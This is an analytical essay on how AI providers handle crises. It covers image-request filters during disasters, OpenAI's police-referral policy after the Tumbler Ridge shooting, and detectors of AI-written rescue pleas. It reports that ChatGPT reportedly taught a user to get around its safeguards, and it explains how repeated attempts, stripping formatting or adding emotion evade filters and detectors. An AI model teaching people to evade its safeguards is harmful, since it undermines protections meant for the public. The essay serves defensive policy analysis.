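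Providers publish little that lets outsiders judge how well they do any of this. Anthropic has disclosed its always-on classifiers, and OpenAI has disclosed its account bans and election cartoons. Wu and colleagues note that xAI has told developers about an identifier attached to requests that helps it trace abuse through its API. These disclosures describe the kinds of control but not what triggers them, so readers can't tell from them whether a company watches for floods or riots. Wu and colleagues recommend that providers scrutinize requests for crisis scenes and report confirmed abuse with explicit denominators. The second recommendation matters because a filter's value depends on what share of the requests it sees are honest.

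### An invented filter, on a dry day and in a flood

In this invented example, a provider receives 200 requests on a normal day for realistic flood scenes in one named place, and 10 of them come from people who mean to deceive. During a flood it receives 20,000, and 6,000 come from such people. Its filter stops 80% of the deceptive requests and wrongly stops 10% of the others.

| | Normal day | During the flood |
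|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 | 20,000 |
| Deceptive requests | 10 | 6,000 |
| Deceptive requests stopped | 8 | 4,800 |
| Deceptive requests missed | 2 | 1,200 |
| Legitimate requests stopped | 19 | 1,400 |
| Share of stopped requests that were deceptive | 30% | 77% |

The filter is equally accurate on both days. What changes is the share of deceptive requests, from 5% to 30%. If s is the share of deceptive requests that the filter stops, f the share of legitimate ones it stops by mistake, and p the share of all requests that are deceptive, then the proportion of its decisions to stop that are right is

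s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

On the normal day, the provider turns away more than two honest users for each deceiver it stops, while during the flood it turns away one honest user for every three or four deceivers. A provider could reasonably reject the first tradeoff and accept the second, which is the basic argument for an event-specific safeguard.

The formula also helps decide when to switch the filter off. With these error rates, half the requests the filter stops are deceptive when p is one in nine, or about 11%. A provider can't observe p directly, but staff can check a random hundred of the stopped requests each day and switch the filter off once fewer than fifty are deceptive. If the filter stays on after requests return to normal, it will stop 570 legitimate requests over the next 30 days to prevent 240 deceptive ones. The filter should also have a fixed expiry date, because the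 most likely reason for it to stay on too long is that the person doing the daily check has moved to another job.

This result depends on the 30% deceptive share, which is a guess. If the flood brings the same 20,000 requests but the deceptive share stays at 5%, because the newcomers are residents, teachers and reporters, the filter stops 800 deceivers and 1,900 honest users. About 30% of the users it stops are then deceivers, the same as on the dry day. A hundredfold rise in requests is therefore not enough reason to tighten restrictions, but it is a reason to have somebody read a sample of the requests.

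A stricter filter would not necessarily be better. If it stopped 95% of deceptive requests and 30% of legitimate ones, then during the flood it would stop 900 more deceptive requests than the original filter and 2,800 more legitimate ones, or about three legitimate requests for each extra deceptive one. The original filter looks good on average partly because it lets the hard cases through.

The figure of 1,200 misses is also optimistic because it assumes that a deceiver gives up after one refusal. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of getting through, someone who tries three times has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who tries ten times has nearly a 90% chance. This is a good reason to combine the filter with account review. A single success can be enough, as when one clip of the Jiangsu bridge reached a television newsroom.

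However, many of the 4,800 fakes that the filter prevents would have done little damage. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* assessed 112 AI-made or AI-altered falsehoods from January 2025 to March 2026 and found that 46 had a substantial potential to cause specific harm, such as unrest or financial loss. The other 66 had little or none. The assessed falsehoods had already found an audience, but the fake from a typical refused request probably never would have.

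The 1,400 people whom the filter wrongly stops include some whose work matters most during a flood. A trainer may need a realistic scene for volunteers who go out the next morning. A satirist may want to show the minister in a rubber dinghy, a joke that will be stale by the following week. Journalists have less need for a realistic generated picture of a flood that they could photograph, but fact-checkers make fakes to explain them, as DW did. A sketch in place of a refusal would satisfy the satirist and perhaps the trainer, but not the fact-checker, who needs a realistic image. A provider could let such users appeal and answer them within an hour, though that requires staff when they are scarcest. Standing exemptions for recognized newsrooms would be quicker, but would favor large, established ones over a local reporter with a personal account.

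### Narrow rules and broad ones

Providers can refuse some requests without guessing at intent, because the result misleads whoever asks for it. A tool can't recover a hidden face from a photograph, so a rule against unmasking or sharpening the face of an unidentified suspect withholds no true information. The rule would have prevented DW's demonstration, and it would occasionally block a harmless request, such as one from a crime novelist. For official photographs, the provider can match uploads to the published files. The Minneapolis pictures came from bystanders' videos, so there the rule would have to cover any request to remove a mask from a person in a real photograph. This broader rule doesn't depend on an event and could stay in force all year. Ordinary brightening and cropping could remain available because they invent nothing.

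A narrow rule could also cover fake official alerts. A chatbot or image tool could decline to make a realistic weather warning for a real place unless a warning is in effect there. This check is feasible in the United States, though perhaps not everywhere, because the National Weather Service publishes its active alerts in a form that software can read. Teachers and broadcasters who need an example could get one with "exercise" printed across the map. A rule that applied only during storms would switch on at the wrong time, because a request for an urgent storm warning is most suspicious when there is no storm.

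Narrow rules would not have stopped the fakes of the metro ceiling, the crocodiles or the bodies in the floodwater, and a rule written in response to each fake would come too late to stop it. A broader rule against photorealistic pictures of a listed event while it lasts would cover the crocodiles and the bodies. The invented filter, with all its errors, is meant to enforce this rule. An even broader block on all pictures of the affected town, or of floods in general, would stop a shop owner's poster about a relief collection, and could fairly be compared to Meta's two-week silence about the Trump shooting.

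A rule that barely affects honest users can be permanent, but a broad rule needs an event to justify it, evidence that the share of deceptive requests has risen, and a rule for when it expires.

Even a perfect rule for handling image requests can't stop people from misusing images that already exist. In November 2024 somebody posted AI-made images of a boy buried under rubble and labelled them as AI-made. Seven weeks later an earthquake struck Xizang, and a user in Qinghai province reposted the images as pictures of the disaster, drawing tens of thousands of shares, comments and likes. According to Newsgd's *Chinese netizen detained for fabricating link*, police detained the user for the false claim. The images were made before the earthquake, so no list of current events could have flagged the original request. People also mislabel genuine footage, as when a man posted a video of the rescue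 after a landslide in Pengshui in July 2026 and called it an earthquake.

### Users who move to open-weight models

Forgers can already get around a hosted service's rules by using open-weight models. According to Wu and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 accepts up to ten reference pictures and can edit selected parts of an image, which is enough to "sharpen" a photo of a suspect. If forgers switch to such models, a hosted service's crisis filter will only inconvenience them while restricting honest customers.

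The objection is right about determined forgers, but few of the people in these cases were determined. The sheriff's picture still had Grok's watermark. In July 2026 a fake video showed a bus plunging off the Nansha Bridge in southern China, with the watermark of ByteDance's Doubao chatbot visible in the corner, according to 新京报's *“公交车从南沙大桥上冲出”系AI生成的假视频* (2026). People who don't bother to crop out a watermark are unlikely to download and install a model during a flood. Those who wanted to help the FBI would have no reason to install one if the tool told them that it can't reveal the face under a mask.

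People refused by one hosted service might well try another, which takes a minute. Because Grok and ChatGPT would both redraw the Kirk suspect, one company's refusal would have achieved little. This objection is stronger than the one about open weights, and the remedy is for providers to adopt the same narrow rules.

The more awkward effect of displacement is that fakes become harder to trace. In the invented flood, suppose that half of the 4,800 deceivers whom the filter stops turn to open-weight models and succeed. There are then 3,600 fakes instead of 6,000, but 2,400 of them probably carry no provenance mark. Fact-checkers face fewer fakes but can identify fewer of them with a quick check. If all 4,800 switched and succeeded, there would be as many fakes as without the filter, and four in five would probably be unmarked. So a provider that expects heavy displacement might do better to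 fulfil some doubtful requests, mark the results visibly and invisibly, and refuse only in the narrow cases. How many people switch is unknown. Wu and colleagues warn that public sources can't be used to estimate undetected private misuse, which would include misuse by displaced users.

The lower quality of open-source generators will not protect people for long. RA-Bench's reviewers recognized open-source videos as AI-generated more easily than commercial ones, but Alibaba already claims that Qwen-Image 2.1 beats one of Google's image models. That claim still needs independent testing.

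### A labeled fake and a detention

Clearly labeling a fake is the mildest safeguard a provider can apply. Police in Chongqing detained the publisher of the bridge-collapse video for six days even though it was labeled, according to Chinese state media reports that Wu and colleagues cite.

The police had some reason to discount the label, since people in a hurry give labels little attention. The Nansha Bridge video alarmed viewers even though its watermark was visible. A video of the Pretti shooting, to which an AI tool had added a muzzle flash, smoke and sparks, drew 45 million views on Facebook although its creator had labeled it "AI enhanced". Many viewers probably took that phrase to mean a clearer picture of what happened. A label that states what is false, such as "this collapse did not happen", would be harder to misread. Providers could print one inside the frame of any generated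 scene that shows a real place in ruins.

Detaining someone who labeled a fake is unjustified, because it punishes them for what viewers overlooked. A satirist in Chongqing who hears of the detention will conclude that a label offers no protection. Officials also take a broad view of what counts as a harmful fake. In November 2026 the police ministry published ten model cases of AI rumors, and *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, lists the Zhangjiajie bridge alongside a man who had made pictures of himself in a police uniform.

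A provider that took its list of false claims from the authorities would adopt such judgments, along with some worse ones. In July 2026, after the wall of the Liulan Dam in Guangxi broke and at least 26 people died, officials asked local journalists to call the breach an "opening" or a "gap", Outlook India reports. In 2021 the authorities arrested officials in Henan, accusing them of concealing or underreporting 139 deaths. A provider's list can safely record that a dam failed at a certain place and time, but if it also records the approved description, the filter will treat a resident's accurate picture of the breach as a fake.

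## Working with police and emergency services

Police in Chongqing detained someone over a fake that carried a label, while Canadian officials faulted a provider for not informing the police. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in the remote town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June without alerting the police.

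### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged a user's conversations describing scenarios of gun violence. Human reviewers decided that she had broken the company's rules, but that her messages fell short of the threshold for referral to the police, which at the time required signs of "credible and imminent planning". *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026), an article for a Canadian internet-law clinic, reports that some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to contact Canadian police.

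Despite the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company then gave the account to the police. In September, a journalist who had revealed some of the conversations said he had learned that the chatbot taught her how to get around its safeguards. The federal government said his report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

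### OpenAI's letter and what followed

Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February, and two days later O'Leary set out the company's changes in a letter to Evan Solomon, the minister for AI. The main change was to the criteria for referring users to the police. OpenAI would no longer expect a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before it made a referral. Specialists in mental health, behavior and law enforcement helped revise the criteria, and the mental health and behavior specialists now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and referrals to local helplines when a distressed user's location is available to ChatGPT.

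O'Leary dated the work with the specialists to "several months ago", so OpenAI had probably begun to loosen its criteria before the shooting. New criteria help with an old case only if somebody reopens it, and she did not promise to review earlier bans. A provider that lowers its threshold could check its recent bans against the new criteria once. That would be a small job compared with monitoring hundreds of millions of users, and it might have led a reviewer to look at the June account again.

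The published wording has changed less than the practice. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still describes the test as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But the attack came eight months after the ban, so it was not imminent at the time in any ordinary sense. If OpenAI would now report such an account, it must be reading "imminent" loosely, and users can't tell from the policy what might get them reported to the police.

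In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) quotes David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, calling the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". By then OpenAI said it had set up the police contact, and the family of a badly injured girl had sued the company for negligence. *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Strickland, 2026) reports that in July the provincial government was planning its own legal action.

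The law has moved more slowly, and OpenAI still decides for itself whom to report. Bill C-34, which the federal government introduced on 10 June, would create a Digital Safety Commission and give chatbot companies a duty to act "responsibly". They would need crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs an AI safety group in Canada, thought the bill's effect would depend heavily on the details (Ridder, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill although it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September, after the report on the chats, she asked the federal government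 to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

### How often OpenAI reports users

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. That is about one for every four million users, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users it had a year earlier. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), the company did not disclose the countries involved, the number of threats against particular people, the number of arrests, or figures for any earlier quarter. Without earlier figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the looser criteria have led to more referrals.

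The company said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories. One concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, accused of discussing, over two months, how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt. Those dates put his arrest around 20 June, so OpenAI made this referral in an earlier quarter than the 200.

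OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the share that proved mistaken. It discloses more about its reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, it sent 126,597 of these to the American clearinghouse that handles them in the first half of 2026. That is about 700 a day, compared with two or three violence referrals a day in the autumn figures.

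US law requires providers to report child abuse material that they know about, while reporting threats is voluntary. The two are only roughly comparable, because software can identify abuse images by matching them to known ones but can't identify a person's intentions that way. Still, the child abuse rules suggest that companies might report too many threats if a law punished them for staying silent but not for over-reporting.

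### Testing a lower threshold

The clearest published success involved a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida. After a breakup in March 2026, he began writing to ChatGPT about his former girlfriend, first about wanting her back and then about raping and killing her. He wrote that he would do it by the end of the month, and described waiting with flowers in the car park of her gym and shooting her and himself if she refused him. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the county sheriff in May. Deputies checked that the woman was safe and found that she had saved screenshots of his harassing texts. They arrested him, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felonies in exchange for eight years' probation, as IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) recounts from *USA Today*.

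This supports reporting users, but not lowering the threshold for doing so. The man had named a target, a weapon, a place and a deadline, so he would have met even criteria that required all four.

The argument for a lower threshold for contacting the police is that someone planning an attack has no reason to tell a chatbot everything, and a reviewer sees only the conversation. The police can find out whether there are guns in the house, whether a school has raised concerns, and whether officers have visited before. A message that proves little by itself may matter a great deal alongside those facts, so a provider that waits until the conversation alone is conclusive keeps the message from the only people who could interpret it. It is impossible to know whether a police visit in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting eight months later.

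The main objection to a looser rule is that it would catch more harmless people. In an invented example, reviewers see 5,000 accounts in a quarter because of violent messages, and 10 of the users will go on to attack someone. A strict rule leads to 40 referrals, 4 of them about future attackers, while a looser rule leads to 400 referrals, 8 of them about future attackers. Of the extra 360 referrals, 4 are about future attackers, or one in 90.

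For each extra attacker the police visited, they would also visit 89 people who would never have hurt anybody. Many people would accept that if each visit were a short conversation with an officer trained in mental health. If the police instead held each of the 89 for 54 days, as the Brazilian authorities held the farmer, those people would spend a total of about 13 years in custody. The right threshold depends on what the police do with a report, which varies by country and isn't under the provider's control. A company that uses one standard worldwide for referring users to the police ignores these differences.

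The police may also receive only one side of a conversation. In Florida they had the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, and the Brazilian farmer's lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over only his client's queries. The replies could show that a user was writing a story, or that the chatbot had encouraged him. They could also embarrass the company, as they did in the Tumbler Ridge case. A provider that sends the police one side of a conversation should send the other too, so that it does not choose which evidence about its own product they see.

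Users lose some privacy even when nobody is reported, because staff have to read a flagged conversation before dismissing it. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality. But Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on the Florida case, points out that American law lets a company voluntarily disclose users' data in an emergency without setting standards for when it should.

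Huxiu also warns that users who expect monitoring will censor themselves, and that people who need help will hide it. The article compares this to *Tarasoff*, the 1970s California case that established therapists' duty to protect people their patients threaten. Therapists had argued that patients would stop confiding in them. The Florida man wrote freely for two months, perhaps because he didn't expect anyone to read his messages. Each time an arrest makes the news, other users learn to expect that someone will read theirs. Nobody seems to have measured how many people have stopped talking to chatbots about violent thoughts, or whether those conversations helped them.

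Giansante argues that AI companies should not set their own standard for reporting, since banks must report suspicious transactions and health professionals must report patients who pose a serious threat. The comparison with doctors is imperfect because a doctor, unlike an AI company, has met the person being reported. The comparison with banks is more useful, partly because Canadian banks send their reports to a specialist agency, which analyzes them and passes those that meet a legal test to the police.

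Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed a similar arrangement in February, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations before anyone calls the police. More strangers would read private chats, but the experts would know local services and have no product to protect. They could also recommend something other than a police visit. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). That works for some families, but parents can also be victims, as in Tumbler Ridge, where the attacker killed her mother.

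A provider should keep its referral threshold the same all year, even in the weeks after an attack, when fear of imitators is greatest. Many more people write about violence then because they are frightened, angry or following the news. Suppose the number of flagged accounts doubles from 5,000 to 10,000 and all of the newcomers are harmless. The looser threshold would then lead to almost 800 referrals for the same 8 attackers, so about one referral in a hundred would involve an attacker instead of one in fifty. Some newcomers might be real imitators, but the proportion would still fall unless the number of attackers also doubled. In the invented flood, by contrast, a temporary filter made sense because the share of deceptive requests rose with the event. During a crisis, a provider should add reviewers so that cases don't wait.

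OpenAI has also chosen permanent rules for what ChatGPT tells people about attacks. It announced on 30 October that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. The limits "apply regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", so they will affect reporters and researchers too. Such details are plentiful online, so most users will lose little. But the rule will need to distinguish clearly between past attacks and those still under way, when people nearby may need to know what weapons the attacker has.

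### Rumors that slow relief

In natural disasters, people ask less about suspects and more about help. Bittle (2026) reports in *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation*, for the environmental magazine Grist, that rumors now spread too fast for American emergency managers to keep up with, and that the confusion slows relief. His main example is the 2023 wildfires on the Hawaiian island of Maui, which killed more than 100 people. Thousands of users shared claims that the government had started the fires with an energy weapon. Another rumor was that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would seize the homes of people who applied for aid. In a community with memories of colonization, that rumor could keep people from applying for money they were entitled to.

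Amber Silver, who teaches emergency management at the University at Albany, told Grist that victims urgently need facts but have almost no way to get reliable information about their own situation. Staff cuts at government agencies have made it harder for officials to answer them.

Chatbots could help with the rumor about the homes because FEMA's rules on aid existed before the fire, so there was no information void like the one that forms when a suspect hasn't been named. A provider could prepare and test answers on aid, insurance and shelters before each hurricane season. Answers about the state of a road or a dam that afternoon can't be prepared in advance, so the chatbot depends on what officials publish.

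Officials have started to use the same chatbots. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama used an AI chatbot to make a graphic, which he published, showing where a "sting jet", a narrow band of violent wind, might threaten the coast. "It did what he wanted it to do, but it was not meteorologically accurate," Laura Myers, who directs a public-safety center at the University of Alabama, told Bittle (2026) in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*. The manager meant well, like the Utah sheriff who posted Grok's version of the Kirk suspect. A rule against generating warnings where none is in effect would not have stopped the graphic because, unlike the false storm alerts on Facebook, it concerned a real storm.

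Most emergency agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts think that local and state staff already use it widely. This is understandable, because emergency managers often write alerts in jargon and leave out things they assume the public knows. A chatbot can turn a forecaster's notes into three plain sentences, which is a much safer task than drawing the forecast. The official supplies the place, hazard, time and instruction, and can check in seconds that the rewrite kept all four unchanged. Nobody can check an invented wind map that way without the data behind it. Providers could design their tools to respond to a request for a map of a real storm either by using official forecast data or by refusing and offering to draft the text.

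Chatbots can also spread errors in official graphics. A chatbot that prefers official sources, as most of the evidence on rumors supports, would have confidently repeated the Alabama error. For weather, it should rank the forecasting service above the county office.

### How responders look for people in need

Responders also search social media for people who need help. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, search teams and aid groups used public messages that volunteers had mapped. During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, stranded Texas residents posted their addresses and asked for rescue.

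Researchers have since automated much of this work. Software collects posts about the disaster and picks out those that ask for rescue. It then extracts an address from each, maps it, and groups nearby requests so that a dispatcher can see where to send boats. One such program, VictimFinder, found rescue requests with an F1 score of 0.919 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of real requests it found with the share of its finds that were real. Newer systems use language models to recognize reports of broken gas pipes or flooded streets and summarize them for emergency services.

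Every step depends on the posts being honest. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) describes how a single false post about people trapped at a plausible address could add a stop to a rescue route. Many such posts would make an empty neighborhood look like the worst-hit part of the city. Zhou and Zhan also tested whether software could prevent this by removing AI-written posts before they reach the map.

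They started with 3,000 real posts from nine disasters between 2012 and 2017, before anyone could have written them with a modern chatbot. For each one they made three more versions:

- the human post, with a language model correcting only spelling, grammar and punctuation;
- a new post that a language model wrote from a list of the facts in the original, such as "earthquake, Philippines, magnitude 7.2, 82 dead";
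- the same AI-written post with a touch of fear, sadness, anger or hope.

The original and proofread versions of each post count as human-written. The other two versions count as AI-written, although they are as accurate as the original. The test therefore shows whether a detector can tell a model's writing from a person's when both report the same facts.

None of the detectors worked without adaptation. Zhou and Zhan tried fourteen combinations of method and language model. The combinations' AUC, the measure that Liang and colleagues used for video detectors, ranged from 40.2% to 51.7%, and guessing gives 50%. Zhou and Zhan then used posts from other disasters to set each detector's cutoff, aiming to wrongly flag no more than 5% of human posts. The best detector caught 3.6% of the AI posts and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the human ones. OSM-Det, a detector built for social media, flagged 39.0%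 of the AI posts and 37.8% of the human ones.

Retraining the last stage of OSM-Det on disaster posts raised its AUC to 81.7%, but much of this performance came from incidental formatting. A simple program that used only seven surface features, such as length, hashtags, links and long dashes, reached 78.4% at separating original human posts from plain AI ones. When Zhou and Zhan removed such marks, the score of a version of the retrained detector fell from 73.3% to 59.4% on the same task. Someone trying to evade detection could also remove them.

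Light proofreading changed the detectors' scores little. That is reassuring for people whose phones correct their spelling, but the test was weak because the model left more than half of the posts unchanged. Adding emotion to AI posts had a larger effect. In the detailed results for two model families, every detector caught fewer of these posts than of the plain ones. A hoaxer trying to get rescue boats sent would presumably write a frightened post rather than a neutral one.

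### Would a detector discard real calls for help?

Suppose 1,000 people in a flood type real calls for help and hoaxers add 100 false ones written by AI. If responders discarded every message a detector flagged, Zhou and Zhan's error rates would produce these results.

| Detector | True calls discarded, of 1,000 | False calls discarded, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| OSM-Det as released | 378 | 39 |
| OSM-Det, retrained on disaster posts | 17 | 28 |
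| Fast-DetectGPT with Qwen, set to balance both errors | 883 | 84 |
| Qwen asked directly who wrote the post, set to spare human posts | 55 | 4 |

The rates come from crisis posts of all kinds, so they may differ for rescue requests. Only the retrained OSM-Det looks usable, and it would still leave 72 of the 100 false calls on the map and remove 17 real ones. If the hoaxers posted 10 messages instead of 100, it would still discard 17 real calls but remove only about 3 false ones.

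In the table, every genuine call for help is also typed by the person who needs it. But a woman who speaks little English might describe her situation to a chatbot and ask it to write the post. The retrained detector would discard her genuine call about 28% of the time, compared with under 2% if she had typed it herself. Because the detector checks only whether AI wrote a message, and not whether the message is true, a more accurate one would discard her call more often, and a perfect one would discard it every time.

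Zhou and Zhan recommend looking for evidence that supports a call for help, such as other posts from the same street, photographs or an accountable source. A dispatcher could also phone the number in the post or compare the address with a flood gauge. A detector's score could at most decide which calls to check first. Sending a boat to an empty house wastes perhaps an hour, while ignoring a real call can lead to a death, so responders should check a doubtful call before discarding it. If hoaxers post hundreds of false calls, checking each one takes too long. An AI provider could then help because, unlike a detector, it can see that one account has asked for the same plea with two hundred different addresses.

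### What each side could give the other

Police and emergency services need different information from providers and have different things to offer them. Providers give the police names and conversations, while emergency services mostly need totals and patterns, which a provider can share without naming any user.

| What one side could give | Direction | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified facts, such as closed roads, open shelters and current alerts | Responders to providers | Partly exists. The US weather service publishes alerts that software can read, but no provider is known to have an agreement to use such feeds in a crisis |
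| A short statement of what nobody knows yet | Responders to providers | Police often publish one, though not in a form meant for chatbots |
| A named contact | Both | Exists between OpenAI and Canadian police. No similar contact with disaster agencies is known |
| Reports of users who threaten violence | Providers to police | Exists: OpenAI made more than 200 in three months |
| User data in an emergency, on request | Providers to police | Exists |
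| Warnings of unusual requests, such as mass-produced rescue pleas | Providers to responders | No public example |
| Confirmation that a picture or recording came from a company's tools | Providers to responders | Exists for marked files, through public checkers |

Emergency requests for data are few but increasing. OpenAI received 28 from police and other agencies in the first half of 2026, up from 10 in the previous six months, when it disclosed data in only one case.

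Most existing arrangements therefore serve the police. The missing ones would take little work to add. A provider could read a public feed of alerts and shelters without signing an agreement or phoning short-staffed agencies. To warn an emergency operations center about unusual requests, the provider would need only a duty officer and the center's contact address. The officer could report that someone had generated two hundred rescue pleas for one district in the past hour, and list the addresses in them so that dispatchers could check those calls first. The officer should not tell dispatchers to discard the calls, because a volunteer group might have been turning voice messages into text for its neighbors.

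Providers should keep requests for rescue separate from reports to the police. Some people on Maui feared they would lose their homes if they asked for aid, and many undocumented migrants would have a stronger reason to fear a chatbot that reports to the police. If someone trapped by water asks a chatbot for help, it should give the local emergency number at once. It could also offer to pass the user's address to rescuers, and only to them, if the user agrees. A provider that promises this has to keep flood messages out of its police referrals, with one exception for threats to someone else's life, and tell users about that exception before they type the address.

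## Proposals for an AI crisis protocol

OpenAI set up its contact for Canadian police only after a shooting. Sam Stockwell, Ardi Janjeva and Broderick McDonald of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, want governments and AI companies to make such arrangements before a crisis. The Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) published their proposals in February 2026 as *Adding Fuel to the Fire*.

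According to Think Digital Partners, the researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and academia, and ran a simulated security incident. They found at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which "AI information threats" played a part. The term covers deepfakes, networks of AI-run accounts, and data poisoning (planting false material in the sources that AI models learn from).

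The 15 crises occurred between July 2024 and December 2025, about one every five weeks. That is often enough to justify a standing plan, but the count doesn't measure how much harm AI did. Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* reports that recommendation algorithms and posts by influential political figures also amplified the Southport rumor. It also quotes Stockwell's estimate that only 4–5% of the disinformation in the European elections came from AI tools.

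A simulated incident can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to act, but it can't show how much a remedy would reduce harm. The same limit applies to a related project by CETaS and the think tank Demos, described in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026). Experts worked through hypothetical crises, tested possible interventions, and picked seven areas where action would do most to strengthen Britain's sources of reliable information.

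### What the Turing researchers recommend

Researchers recommend that chatbots show a pop-up warning that their results can't be relied on while an incident is still unfolding, according to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news*. They cite two of Grok's mistakes. It dismissed genuine police footage of a Unite the Kingdom protest as fake, a claim seen by two million people, and it called a deepfake of the Bondi Beach shooting authentic. A pop-up would have warned the person asking, but probably few of the people who later saw the claim about the protest.

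The chatbot also needs a way to detect that an incident is unfolding. One simple signal is the age of the pages it finds. If every page about an event is less than a day old, the chatbot can show the warning without waiting for anyone to declare a crisis. Last night's football results would also meet this test, and users would soon stop reading a warning that appeared beside every new story, so the software would also have to look for signs of danger, such as deaths or evacuations.

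Warnings can also describe the falsehoods users are likely to see. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (2025) recommends "prebunking", or showing people common kinds of fakes before they encounter them, such as exaggerated damage footage and invented official warnings. It suggests doing this ahead of hurricane, wildfire, flu and election seasons. Earthquakes don't have a season, but the hoaxes that follow them are fairly predictable, so a chatbot could mention in the first minute that people often repost old tsunami videos after an earthquake, even before anything is known about the current one.

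The government would prepare a crisis plan for AI information threats, with monitoring indicators and severity thresholds. Indicators are things officials can track, such as how many people have seen a fake, and thresholds are the levels at which they have to act. For instance, they might alert ministers once a fake about an attack passes a million views. Views are easy to count, but a threshold based on them would flag a popular joke and miss a post accusing a local man that only 300 people have seen, all of whom know where he lives. A threshold based on harm, such as a crowd gathering outside a house, would be more accurate but might be reached too late.

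If companies and government used the same scale, a minister who raised the level could change what chatbots answer. Some respondents to Ofcom's consultation on platforms feared something like this. Ofcom replied that each company would decide whether a crisis was occurring on its service, and that the regulator's measures created no emergency powers. An AI protocol could separate the government's decisions from the providers' in the same way. When the government set a level, a provider would have to review the event and record its decision, but would not have to apply any particular safeguard.

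The Turing researchers also want formal data-sharing between government and AI companies so that both can act quickly. Officials and platforms already have informal contact. In a written answer of 5 June 2026, a minister said the government "routinely engages with platforms" on information risks that threaten public safety or national security (UK Parliament, 2026). A formal process would leave a record of each request, making improper ones easier to refuse. It could also make requests for users' conversations seem routine, unless the agreement rules them out.

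Officials can learn a lot without data from AI companies. Stockwell describes how, after the Southport murders, the Social Media Analytics and Reporting Tool (SMART), which uses AI to classify posts, showed how quickly false claims spread and where in the UK they were concentrated. That allowed officials to aim accurate messages at those places. AI companies could add information about the questions people ask in private, which public posts don't show. If thousands of people in one city suddenly ask whether the tap water is safe, a provider could tell the water company, which may not know about the rumor. The provider would only need to share a total for the city, not names or conversations.

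### Why the Frontier Model Forum does not cover crises

The Turing researchers' final proposal for industry is that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members build the most advanced AI models, should open new channels for sharing intelligence about threats. The Forum already has a sharing agreement, signed in March 2025. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

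The agreement covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines:

- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's rules) and data poisoning;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

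The fake airport video from the Israel-Iran war fits none of these categories. Someone made it by asking a video tool for a wrecked airport, which required no flaw, break-in or dangerous new ability. Members could warn one another about a prompt that tricks an image generator into making forbidden riot scenes, because it would count as a vulnerability. But they would have no category for reporting that a riot had started and that people were requesting fakes of it.

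Members could reasonably disagree about whether to report propaganda aimed at chatbots, such as the Pravda network's. It resembles data poisoning, which the agreement names, but chatbots that cite a Pravda page have often found it through a live search, which doesn't change the model.

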